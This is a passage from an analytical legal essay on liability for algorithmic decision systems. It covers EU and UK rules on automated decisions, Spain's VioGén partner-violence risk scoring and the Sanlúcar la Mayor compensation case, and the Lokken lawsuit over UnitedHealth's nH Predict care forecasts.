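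The court did not define "strongly", and a raw rate of agreement would be a poor measure of reliance. In Dane County the judge agreed with the recommendation three times in four, but he would have agreed seven times in ten without it. Utah's judges, who rejected most recommendations of release, were plainly not drawing strongly on them. To prove reliance, a claimant would ideally have a comparison like these, with some decisions made without the score. Few organisations run one, so courts will probably infer reliance from how rarely staff override a score and how much time they have to do so.

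The ruling concerns contracts, but its reasoning could apply to the triage assistant. If the nurse nearly always calls patients in the order on her screen, the ranking may count as the decision. The hospital would then need a legal basis, and because health data is involved, under Article 22 that basis must be explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. A patient who waited too long could demand an explanation and claim compensation for a breach. The family of the woman who died might have neither right, because the GDPR does not protect the data of dead people, although some member states do.

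### Dun & Bradstreet: what counts as an explanation

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice explained this requirement in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit too weak.

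The court said the company must explain, in terms she can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because she would not understand a complex formula, and neither is a detailed account of every step. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Loomis, for example, might have been told that with eight arrests instead of twelve he would have scored 6 instead of 8 (the figures are invented). He could then have disputed the weight given to his arrests, which the Wisconsin court left him unable to do.

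The court rejected any automatic rule on trade secrets. A company that wants to withhold information must give it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to know. Under that procedure, a Wisconsin judge would at least have seen COMPAS's weights.

The words "actually applied" matter for systems that change. If an earlier version made the decision, explaining the current one is not enough, so a company that updates its model often will have to keep old versions, or at least a record of what each did. The court did not discuss this, but the conclusion is hard to avoid. After Wisconsin changed its norm group, the department would need both sets of norms to explain scores from before and after January 2016.

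### Police and criminal courts

Neither ruling applies directly to police or criminal courts, because the GDPR excludes the work of authorities that prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes or carry out sentences. The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 covers that work instead. Its Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decisions and guarantees at least the right to human intervention.

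Article 11 is worded closely enough to Article 22 that the SCHUFA reasoning could carry over, for instance to the risk scores that Spanish police assign to victims of partner violence. It would not fit exactly, because the court developed its test for a case in which one organisation produced the score and another made the decision. A police force often does both, so the question would be whether the officer had really exercised their own judgement. A criminal judge who hears the defendant and reads the file will rarely be found to have drawn strongly on a score, so Article 11 would give little help to a European defendant in Loomis's position.

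The right to an explanation is weaker too. The directive gives people access to their data but, unlike the GDPR, does not list the logic behind a decision as something they can request. States can also restrict access to protect an investigation, and data protection authorities have no power over courts acting as courts. A defendant would do better to invoke the right to a fair trial and an effective remedy.

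That right has already had practical effect in one area of policing. In Ligue des droits humains (C-817/19, 2022), the Court of Justice considered the screening of air passengers' data for signs of terrorism and serious crime, under a law requiring the authorities to fix their criteria in advance. It held that this requirement rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or their weights, without human review. It added that if nobody can explain why a program flagged a passenger, she may lose the chance of an effective remedy. The decision depends on the wording of one law, but it is the clearest instance of a court prohibiting drift outright, whereas the Wisconsin court only warned about it.

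### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to loosen Article 22 as part of a package of digital reforms. A company could then use a fully automated decision where one is necessary for a contract, even if a human could have made the decision. The proposal would not change what counts as a decision, so the SCHUFA test would still apply. The existing article remains in force until the European Parliament and the member states agree on the proposal. Lenders face stricter rules under a consumer credit directive that applies from 20 November 2026. If a lender assesses creditworthiness by automated means, the borrower can ask for human intervention, a clear explanation and a review of the decision. The AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for high-risk systems.

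The United Kingdom, by contrast, has loosened its rules on automated decisions. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on such decisions took effect in February 2026, replaced a general prohibition with permission subject to safeguards. An organisation may now automate significant decisions on most legal grounds if it tells the people affected, lets them respond and contest the result, and offers human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, so a British hospital gains less from the change than a bank does.

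The Act also defines a solely automated decision, the concept disputed in SCHUFA, as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which includes risk scores. Simply approving a risk score should therefore not count as meaningful involvement in Britain either. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

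Similar rules cover the police, with an extra exception. A force can skip the safeguards where they would, for example, obstruct an investigation, as long as a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Someone scored as dangerous may therefore learn of the score only after officers have acted.

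## Spain's VioGén system and the state's liability for a low risk score

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, police officers enter facts about the couple into a program called VioGén, which rates how likely he is to attack her again. The rating determines how much protection the police give her. The main danger for her is a score that is too low, rather than too high as for a defendant scored by COMPAS. Spain's Interior Ministry (Ministerio del Interior) launched VioGén in 2007 and still designs the form, runs the software and writes the rules, so it cannot blame an outside provider. Police use the system everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country, and it held 106,992 active cases in November 2026, as Elia (2026) reports in *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección*.

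### From 35 questions to police protection

According to *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, the form has 35 items on subjects such as weapons, threats and jealousy. Officers fill it in and should check the woman's account against other sources. Each risk factor present adds its weight to a total, and fixed cut-offs turn the total into a risk level. In version 4, a total above 21.9 out of 77 meant medium risk, and one above 45.3 meant extreme risk.

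The table combines the current rules, from the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), with Eticas' figures for 2021, when the current "low" level was still split into two.

| Level | Main police measures | Next assessment due within | Share of active cases, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Advice, emergency numbers, occasional contact | 60 days with a court order in force, 90 without | 87.1% |
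| Medium | Occasional patrols near her home, work and children's school | 30 days | 12.0% |
| High | Frequent checks on the man's movements; police ask prosecutors for an electronic tag | 7 days | 0.83% |
| Extreme | Permanent guard | 72 hours | 0.02% |

In 2021 the extreme level covered about 14 women out of 69,469.

Officers may raise the level if they know something the form leaves out, but they may not lower it. This is sensible because a rating that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. But Eticas cites 2014 data in which officers kept the system's result 95% of the time. As with the Dane County judge, agreement alone does not prove that they relied on it. The ministry says the officer makes the final decision.

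In 2022, officers in Madrid filled in the VioGén form for Lobna Hemid. The system rated her low risk, and she went home without further protection. Her husband spent that night in custody and was released the next day. Seven weeks later, he stabbed her to death. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a syndicated New York Times investigation, describes the case.

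### How often a low rating was wrong

According to ministry figures in the same investigation, 8% of women at the lowest risk level and 14% of those rated low reported being harmed again. These figures leave out women who were attacked and told nobody. Between 2007 and 2024, partners or former partners killed at least 247 women whom police had assessed with VioGén. A judicial review of 98 of these killings found that VioGén had put 55 of the women at one of the two lowest risk levels.

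Most women get low ratings. If the 98 killings had been spread across the risk levels in the same proportions as the active cases of 2021, about 85 would have followed a low rating. On this rough comparison, women rated medium or higher were about five times as likely to be killed as the others, even though police were giving them more protection. The rating is therefore informative, but more than half of the killings followed a rating that brought little more than advice. Madrid's regional government has asked for a review of the questionnaires because three of the last four women killed there since October 2025 were rated low. Roughly that proportion would be expected from the share of low ratings alone.

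Killings are hard to predict because they are rare. In 2019 the ministry added a separate scale for the risk of homicide, which alerts judges to the most dangerous cases. Eticas gives its sensitivity as .084, evidently a misprint for 0.84, and its specificity as 0.60. The scale would then flag 84% of the women whose partners go on to kill them and 40% of the rest. If 13 out of 100,000 women were going to be killed, the scale would flag 11 of them and about 40,000 others, which is more women than the police can guard.

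VioGén also cannot assess the risk to women the police do not know about. Of the 47 women killed by partners or former partners in 2026 up to late November, 34 had no earlier complaint on record against the man, according to AIthropology Lab's *Quién carga con la prueba* (2026).

Outsiders have had little chance to check the official studies. Eticas notes that most of the researchers who published on VioGén had also helped to develop it, and the ministry never gave Eticas the original data. Eticas's founder, Gemma Galdon, told ABC News that the engineers had no data on what happened to women after they were scored. Eticas counted 71 women killed up to 2021 after a rating of medium or lower. The 2025 rules, perhaps in response to this criticism, now require a specialist unit to add a report to the system after every killing or attempted killing.

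The ministry defends VioGén by saying that officers make the decisions, that it keeps revising the tool, and that killings have fallen by more than 20% since official counting began, as La Voz de Galicia's *Bajo la lupa el sistema de protección VioGén* (2026) reports. The count began in 2003, four years before VioGén, and Spain changed its laws and courts over the same period, so we cannot credit the fall to the system alone. Researchers cannot measure VioGén's effect with a controlled experiment, because that would mean leaving some threatened women unassessed.

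### Eighteen years of revisions

The ministry states in its 2025 rules that VioGén does not learn from data and that its cut-offs stay fixed while it is in use. It therefore cannot drift as a self-learning system can. Its moral behaviour changes when the ministry revises it, and a senior official signs each new set of rules. The ministry issued the first protocol in 2007, amended it that year and in 2008, and replaced it in 2016, 2019 and 2025.

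These revisions probably affected who got protection. The share of active cases rated medium or higher rose from 5.8% in 2015 (about 3,000 cases) to 12.9% in 2021 (about 8,900), according to a table published by Eticas, although Eticas describes the spread of ratings as stable. The share rated at the lowest level fell fastest between 2015 and 2016, from 68% to 56%, and the ministry introduced a new form in 2016. Some of the change may be due to changes in who was reporting violence.

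The 2025 revision abolished the lowest level, "no risk appreciated", because some women in it had suffered serious attacks. The revision also changed the reassessment deadlines. Under the older rules, a woman at that level with no court order had no scheduled reassessment, and a woman rated low had one within 60 days. Women in both groups are now rated low, and those with no court order wait up to 90 days.

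With a fixed number of officers, any change in the weights also moves protection from some women to others. The designers of version 4 set its cut-offs partly according to the resources available for protection. In an invented example, a police force can give medium-level protection to 100 women, but 200 need it. The 100 women in group A have injuries from earlier beatings. Without protection, their partners would assault 30 of them again and kill one. The 100 women in group B have no injuries, but their partners have threatened suicide, which was the strongest predictor of homicide in the research behind the 2019 scale. Without protection, their partners would assault 15 of them again and kill three. Full protection would prevent half of the assaults and half of the killings, and half-strength protection would prevent a quarter of each.

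| Choice | Women protected | Assaults prevented | Killings prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries weigh more | Group A | 15 | 0.5 |
| Suicide threats weigh more | Group B | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Lower cut-off, patrols split | Both, at half strength | 11.25 | 1 |

If the ministry changes the weights to favour group B, it prevents one more killing but 7.5 fewer assaults. Many people would agree with that choice, but the women in group A lose their patrols even though their danger has not changed.

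A larger revision will add indicators including strangulation attempts, attacks during pregnancy, digital violence and threats to kill children, according to El País' *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026). Juan José López Ossorio, an official who works on the system, told the newspaper that some existing indicators would probably be removed because they no longer mattered statistically. Officers still use them in the meantime. A university team is recalibrating the tool and testing whether AI would improve it. El Español's *VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas* (2026) quotes the team's director, who calls it a red line that an algorithm may not decide alone. By December 2026 the ministry had studied dozens of killings and attempted killings and was finishing the new protocol, but Borraz (2026), in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de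 riesgo para VioGén*, reports that its introduction will be left to the next government.

### The Sanlúcar la Mayor judgment

On 17 September 2016 a woman reported to the Guardia Civil (a national police force) in Sanlúcar la Mayor, near Seville, that her husband had beaten her, and she asked for a protection order. A medical report recorded scratches on her neck and a bruise under her eye. She also said he had forced her to have sex. The officers filed a rating of "no risk appreciated", then the lowest level, and a judge refused the order. Five days later her husband burst into a town equality office while staff were interviewing her, and she was so frightened that she wet herself. The Guardia Civil was in contact with that office but did not change the rating. In October he stabbed her to death in the street in front of their two children.

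Her parents and children claimed compensation from the ministry, and on 30 September 2020 the Audiencia Nacional, a Madrid court that hears claims against ministries, ruled for them. It awarded €20,000 to each parent and €70,000 to each child, a total of €180,000 (The Local, *Spanish court orders compensation for gender victim's family*, 2020). Magro Servet (2021), a Supreme Court judge, sets out the reasoning at length in *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración*.

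The state's lawyers argued that no law makes a police rating binding on a judge, and that the judge alone had refused the order. The Council of State, which advises the government on such claims, had recommended rejecting the family's claim and suggested they allege judicial error instead. The court accepted that the judge was free to disagree with the police and that the officers had followed the protocol's formal steps. But it held that the rating was inadequate, and that this mattered because the rating set the level of police protection and informed the judge. It relied on a dissenting opinion from within the Council of State that listed matters the officers could have investigated, including a claim that the husband had tried to kill his first wife.

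### Liability without a software defect

Article 106.2 of the Spanish constitution entitles people to compensation for harm resulting from the functioning of public services, except in cases of force majeure. Under the statute that implements it, a claimant must show that identifiable people suffered actual harm, that the administration's conduct caused it, and that the victims had no legal duty to bear it. The claimant need not prove that any official was at fault, and the state can be liable even if the service was working normally.

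The family therefore did not have to prove a software defect. Their complaint was about police protection, and VioGén was only one part of it. The same ministry was responsible whether the weights were wrong, the officers had entered the wrong answers, or they should have overridden the result. Estévez Mendoza, in *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*, describes the judgment as imposing liability for a calculation error, but in the passages that Magro Servet quotes, the court criticises the investigation and does not examine the formula.

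The ministry had introduced the 2016 form only eight weeks before the woman's complaint. Because of the rule, the family's case also did not depend on whether the old form would have rated her higher, which would have been a central question in a product liability case.

On causation, the court conceded that better protection might not have saved her, but held it was enough that a proper assessment could have made it possible to foresee or prevent the murder. It awarded much less than the roughly €376,000 claimed, partly because the killer and the judge's refusal had also contributed. Although the liability is formally strict, much of the court's reasoning concerned what the officers had failed to do. When the complaint is that the state did not prevent a crime, the test comes close to negligence, except that the claimant does not have to identify a negligent person.

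A woman who lost protection after the weights were revised would have a harder case if the officers had entered every answer correctly. Spanish law excludes harms that nobody could have foreseen or avoided given the scientific knowledge of the time, and the ministry would argue that its formula reflected the best research available. That defence weakens as the ministry's own files accumulate reports on killings. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez point out that every risk tool makes errors, and ask whether the state must answer for them under its international duties to prevent violence against women. In Kurt v. Austria (2021), the European Court of Human Rights required authorities to assess the risk to victims of such violence thoroughly and on their own initiative, though it found that Austria had done so.

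### The same claim in the United States

An American family in this position would probably lose, even if no official claimed immunity. In DeShaney v. Winnebago County (1989), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not generally oblige the state to protect people from private violence. In Castle Rock v. Gonzales (2005), it rejected the claim of a Colorado mother whose husband killed their three daughters after police had failed to enforce a restraining order against him. The woman in Sanlúcar la Mayor had no restraining order, so her family's claim would probably be weaker.

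Immunity adds further obstacles. People cannot sue a state for damages under the main federal civil rights statute. They can sue individual officers, but qualified immunity protects officers unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. Cities lack this immunity but are liable only if their own policy or custom caused a constitutional violation. Adopting a risk score would count as a policy, but a low score would seldom violate the Constitution. The main exception is discrimination. In Thurman v. City of Torrington (1984), a federal court in Connecticut let a woman sue because police had allegedly given less protection to people attacked by their partners than to other victims. A score that deliberately gave some women less protection because of their race could face the same challenge.

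Spain also shields its officers, but the state pays in their place. Claimants must sue the administration, which can then recover money from officials who acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

State negligence law is a little more promising, because most states have given up part of their immunity. But many of their courts hold that the police owe a duty to the public at large, not to any one person. In Riss v. City of New York (1968), a woman lost her case even though she had repeatedly asked the police for protection from a rejected suitor, who then hired a man to throw lye in her face. New York courts later allowed claims where the police had promised to protect someone who then relied on the promise, but a low rating is closer to a refusal than to a promise.

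Many American laws also protect officials' policy choices. Under the Federal Tort Claims Act, the federal government is not liable for discretionary policy judgements, but it can be liable when an employee ignores a mandatory instruction, as the Supreme Court explained in Berkovitz v. United States (1988). If a federal agency ran a system like VioGén, an officer who skipped a required reassessment could expose the government to a claim. The decision about which women's danger should count for more would almost certainly be protected, because it was a deliberate policy choice.

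## The nH Predict lawsuit over denied care for older patients

Private insurers do not share the state's immunity, but American patients who sue one over its software can still lose most of their case before anyone examines the software. This happened to the families who sued UnitedHealth Group over nH Predict, a program that forecasts how many days of care an older patient will need after leaving hospital. They allege that its forecasts determined when the insurer stopped paying. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, in which the government pays a private insurer to provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health insurance for Americans over 65 and some younger disabled people. About half of Medicare's members now have these plans.

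### From a forecast to the end of a stay

After a stroke or a broken hip, a patient may need weeks of nursing and physiotherapy in a skilled nursing facility. The insurer decides whether to pay when the hospital asks for admission (prior authorization), and again during the stay, when it can give notice that coverage is about to end. Most public statistics concern admissions, while the lawsuit is mainly about UnitedHealth ending coverage during a stay.

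nH Predict compares a patient with similar earlier patients and estimates the length of stay. Its database covers about six million people, according to the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. It also estimates how much therapy the patient will get, how far she will recover and where she will probably go next. The company behind it, naviHealth, began managing this care for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought the company in May 2020. Humana, another large insurer, has also used nH Predict.

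Like the cost-based algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the forecast relies on a proxy for need. It uses records of how long earlier patients stayed, and some of them left because an insurer stopped paying. If naviHealth retrained the model on stays that it had itself cut short, the forecasts would get shorter even if no one intended it. The court filings cited here do not establish whether naviHealth has done this.

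The plaintiffs' more serious allegation is that UnitedHealth required employees to follow the forecasts or be fired. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day forecast, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to a coordinator's average, she could let one patient stay longer only by sending others home sooner.

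A target like this can matter more than the model. An insurer that let stays run 20% over the forecast would treat patients quite differently with the same software. Tightening the target would change the system's moral behaviour, and no test of nH Predict would detect the change.

### What the Senate investigators found

In October 2024 the staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, based on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare (the group's insurance arm), Humana and CVS. UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of requests for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022, according to a news report in the records of the North Dakota Legislature (2025). Its refusal rate for skilled nursing facilities rose ninefold to 12.6% in 2022, which implies a rate of about 1.4% in 2019. In 2022, UnitedHealthcare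 and CVS refused post-acute care at about three times their overall refusal rates, and Humana refused it at more than 16 times its overall rate.

The investigators also found that in December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using AI to predict which denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. The company may never have built such a tool. If it did, it could use the predictions to correct its mistakes early, or to deny care to the people least likely to appeal.

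Refusals rose after naviHealth's arrival, but it is hard to say how much of the rise came from nH Predict. UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use the program for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, which take more seriously ill patients. Yet naviHealth refuses requests for these settings most often, at 68% and 73% according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. UnitedHealth also says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict in prior authorization in May 2023. If the program had been the main cause of refused admissions to nursing facilities, the refusal rate should have fallen after that. But Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, writing for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), put the rate at 12.9% in June 2024, slightly higher than in 2022. The program may never have been the main cause, or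 staff may have kept the habits they formed while using it.

The senators' figures for 2024 come from the inspector general of the federal health department. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that naviHealth refused 14% of requests for nursing-facility admission, compared with 11% at insurers that handled requests themselves and 9% at other contractors. Insurers overall refused 40% of requests for people who already lived in a nursing home and 11% for everyone else. Some refusals of residents may be right, because a resident can sometimes get enough therapy without moving to skilled care. But according to the senators, naviHealth refused residents nearly 50% more often than other insurers, which suggests that its own practices also contribute to the refusals.

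### Why only the contract claims survived

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The estates of Lokken and another patient, Dale Tetzloff, sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023 on behalf of everyone in the same position. More patients joined later.

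UnitedHealth asked the court to dismiss the case on two grounds. The first was that the patients had not finished Medicare's four-level appeals process, which ends at the Medicare Appeals Council. None of them had finished it. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim agreed that the requirement applied but waived it. The patients alleged that UnitedHealth sent a new denial whenever someone won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got near the last level so that none reached a court. If that was true, as the judge had to assume at this stage, finishing the process was practically impossible. Patients who went without care in the meantime could also suffer harm that a later payment would not repair.

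The second ground was pre-emption, the rule that federal law displaces state law. Federal standards for Medicare Advantage "supersede any State law or regulation" on these plans, except for laws on licensing and solvency. Before 2003 this covered only state laws inconsistent with the federal standards. Now a state claim fails if the law behind it covers the same subject as a federal standard, even if the two agree. Tunheim therefore asked what he would have to decide under each of the seven claims.

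| Claim | What the court would have to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Did UnitedHealth keep its written promise about who decides? | Goes ahead |
| Breach of the implied duty of good faith | The same | Goes ahead |
| Unjust enrichment | Which payments did the patients have a right to? | Displaced |
| Insurance bad faith | Were the denials, and the use of nH Predict, reasonable? | Displaced |
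| Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes (three claims) | Did UnitedHealth use reasonable standards to handle claims? | Displaced |

In the document that describes a member's coverage, UnitedHealthcare promised that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services you receive". To enforce that promise, the court only has to compare what UnitedHealth did with what it wrote. Tunheim confirmed in June 2025 that the case is limited to breaches of the coverage documents.

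Oddly, the patients cannot ask the court whether it was reasonable to let software cut off their care, which is their real complaint, but they can ask whether the insurer had promised not to. The contract claim has one advantage when a system changes, because a promise about who decides applies to every version of the software, so the plaintiffs do not have to prove that any version was defective. In the invented triage case, the hospital's contract promised only accuracy, and a promise like UnitedHealth's would have given the hospital more grounds to sue.

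The claim also has weaknesses. An insurer can drop the sentence from next year's documents. "Clinical Services Staff" is a broad phrase that could cover a nurse who does whatever the forecast suggests. Contract damages usually cover money lost, such as the cost of care, but not pain or death, so the family of someone who could not afford to keep paying and died without care might recover less than the Lokkens. The plaintiffs also cite a second promise, to give members accurate written reasons for a denial, which UnitedHealth would have broken if the forecast was an unstated reason.

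### UnitedHealth's account

According to Tunheim's ruling, UnitedHealth denied any use of nH Predict. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) later stated that naviHealth uses the program, but not to deny care. According to the company, about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physiotherapists and other licensed professionals, work with patients and facilities and may approve care but not refuse it. A coordinator who is unsure whether a patient meets Medicare's criteria passes the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who reviews the patient's records and decides without relying on nH Predict. The company says the program helps families and staff plan for the patient's discharge, for example by arranging care at home.

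According to the same filing, coordinators use the program to help set the dates for reviewing whether a patient still qualifies, though they make the final choice. So even on UnitedHealth's account, the forecast affects when a patient's coverage is reviewed. Suppose two patients are recovering at the same rate, but the program forecasts 14 days for one and 21 for the other. The first may be reviewed a week earlier, when she is less well, and a physician who applies Medicare's criteria correctly can then end her coverage a week earlier.

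The program influenced the decision in that case but did not make it. The Wisconsin court had difficulty with the same distinction when it allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score but not to let it determine the sentence. The Lokken plaintiffs are in a better position than Loomis was, because they can obtain the insurer's internal documents.

### The order of 9 March 2026

In August 2025 UnitedHealth asked the court to limit the first stage of discovery to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases, and the court refused. The plaintiffs then requested documents in seven categories. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota granted much of the request (*Order*, 2026).

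UnitedHealth must hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also name the developers. The order covers how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations on post-acute care, including the medical directors. It also covers the work of UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board, government investigations into the program, and any savings on post-acute care that UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth.

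The order excludes the program's source code, data and rules, and the medical guidelines behind it, because Elkins did not think they were relevant to a contract claim. Northpointe, by contrast, had kept its weights from Loomis as a trade secret. Elkins's reason is fairly good, since whether a physician made a decision doesn't depend on the formula she was shown or ignored. But without the code and data, the plaintiffs cannot rerun the forecasts for the patients who died, or check whether the program became stricter from one version to the next, so the lawsuit may establish who decided without establishing whether the forecasts were any good.

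The dates the order covers may matter more than the code. UnitedHealth wanted to disclose nothing from before July 2019, when it says it began using the program. Elkins ordered it to produce its policies for assessing these claims from January 2017 onwards, because a change in UnitedHealth's practices when it adopted nH Predict is "directly relevant" to the claims. Other courts could apply the same reasoning to a hospital that installs an update. What staff did before the update would then be relevant evidence, and a hospital that had kept only its current policies would struggle to defend itself.

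### The dispute over damages

The plaintiffs want two alternative kinds of damages. One is compensation for the breach itself, such as the cost of care that families paid for. The other is a "price premium", the difference between what members paid for their plans and what plans with software-made decisions were worth. For example, if a member paid $40 a month for a plan worth $30, they could claim $10 for each month. The price premium suits a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many, because the court would not have to examine each patient's medical records. UnitedHealth points out that many members pay no premium for their plans.

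UnitedHealth has also raised the filed-rate doctrine, which bars lawsuits that challenge prices a regulator has approved. Insurers submit bids each year to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), filed on 10 August, the company said it had learned only in April that the plaintiffs thought misleading bids had inflated its rates. The plaintiffs replied in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that their overpayment theory had been in the case since 2023 and that the company had waited too long. UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) on 4 September. The filing has the same title as the draft attached to the motion, so the defence is probably now in the case. Even if the defence succeeds, it should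 not affect claims for the cost of care that families bought themselves.

No witness to the facts had given a deposition (sworn testimony before trial) by August 2026. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify the class, and UnitedHealth until 4 March 2027 to respond. The parties must finish gathering facts by 11 March 2027, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than five years after Lokken's coverage ended.

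### The 90% error rate

Much of the publicity about the case repeats the claim in the original *Class Action Complaint* (2023) that UnitedHealth knew nH Predict had a 90% error rate. The figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also states that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If UnitedHealth denied 1,000 stays, about 2 patients would appeal, and both would probably win. The other 998 denials could all have been right or all wrong, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 100%.

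The result depends on who appeals. Suppose that reviewers reverse every wrong denial and no right ones, and that a patient is k times as likely to appeal a wrong denial as a right one. If e is the share of all denials that are wrong, the ratio of wrong to right denials among the appeals is k × e / (1 − e). A reversal rate of 90% means that this ratio is 9, so

e = 9 / (9 + k)

If patients are equally likely to appeal right and wrong denials, k is 1 and 90% of all denials are wrong. If they are 10 times as likely to appeal a wrong denial, the share is 47%, and at 50 times it is 15%. Counting more appeals would make the 90% figure more precise but would not help determine k. One reason to expect a high k is that patients who are ready to go home have no reason to appeal. But the frailest patients may have good cases and nobody to help them appeal, which would lower k.

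The 0.2% is doubtful too. It matches a figure that KFF, a health research organisation, published for Affordable Care Act plans, which are a different market. The inspector general found that patients or their doctors appealed 18% of refusals of nursing-facility admission, and that insurers reversed 95% of those. Of 1,000 refusals, that makes 180 appeals and 171 reversals. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 17% of the refusals were wrong, a much higher minimum than 0.2%, and up to 99% were if the unappealed refusals were wrong too. But these figures cover admissions at 19 insurers in June 2024, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for admissions by then.

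A reversal does not always mean that the first decision was a mistake. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed refusals, according to Healthcare Dive, which also quotes the insurers' association AHIP as saying that many refusals result from errors in the paperwork doctors submit. An insurer that gets the right documents on appeal may properly change its answer. The plaintiffs themselves allege that UnitedHealth pays some late appeals to keep them out of court. That allegation helped persuade Tunheim to waive the appeals requirement, but it weakens the 90% figure, because a payment made to end a dispute is weak evidence of who was right. Reversals by the independent reviewers who hear the first appeal when an insurer ends a stay are better evidence of mistakes.

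The best way to find the error rate is to review denials whether or not anyone appealed. The inspector general did this in 2022 with a random sample of prior authorization refusals from one week of 2019, and found that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's rules. That sample covered every kind of care and many insurers, so it does not give the error rate for nH Predict. For Lokken, independent physicians could judge a random sample of 400 decisions to end coverage without seeing nH Predict's forecast. If they found 30% of the decisions wrong, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points.

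Even then, the plaintiffs would need other evidence to connect the wrong decisions to the program. If coverage usually ended on the forecast day, even for patients whose notes showed a slow recovery, that would be strong evidence that staff followed the forecast. Data on how often medical directors rejected proposed denials and how long they spent on each case would also help. Comparing insurers that hired naviHealth with similar ones that did not could show how much of the rise in denials would have happened anyway. The senators asked UnitedHealthcare in July 2026 how many notices ending coverage it had issued since 2023, how many patients had appealed them, and how many of those who won then received another notice. The last number would test the allegation of repeated denials.

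### Humana and Cigna

Patients sued Humana in Kentucky in December 2023 over the same program, with allegations nearly identical to those against UnitedHealth. If a court finds that only one insurer's staff followed the forecasts, the difference will lie in how each insurer used nH Predict.

The suit against Cigna, which began in California in 2023, concerns a simpler system called PxDx. It flags claims in which the diagnosis is not on Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses for the test or treatment. The plaintiffs allege that Cigna's doctors then signed denials in batches, at about one a second. Most of the claims come under employers' health plans, which a different federal law governs, but the plans' wording matters here too. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed because the plans said that a medical director would determine whether care was necessary.

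Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on 30 October 2026 the Cigna plaintiffs asked the court to certify a class of 3 million people. They argue that a class action is the only realistic way to handle the case. Their class may be easier to certify than the one in *Lokken*, because a batch signature works the same way for everyone in the batch, whereas UnitedHealth can argue that thousands of coordinators and physicians each used their own judgement.

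### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Federal rules require Medicare Advantage insurers to have a physician or another suitable professional review a denial on medical grounds before issuing it. Since January 2024, the rules have also specified that the decision must consider the patient's own medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. CMS guidance from February 2024 applied these requirements to software like nH Predict. Insurers may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will stay, but they cannot end care based on the prediction alone and must first reassess the patient's condition. CMS later proposed further rules on insurers' use of AI but did not adopt them in its final rule of April 2025.

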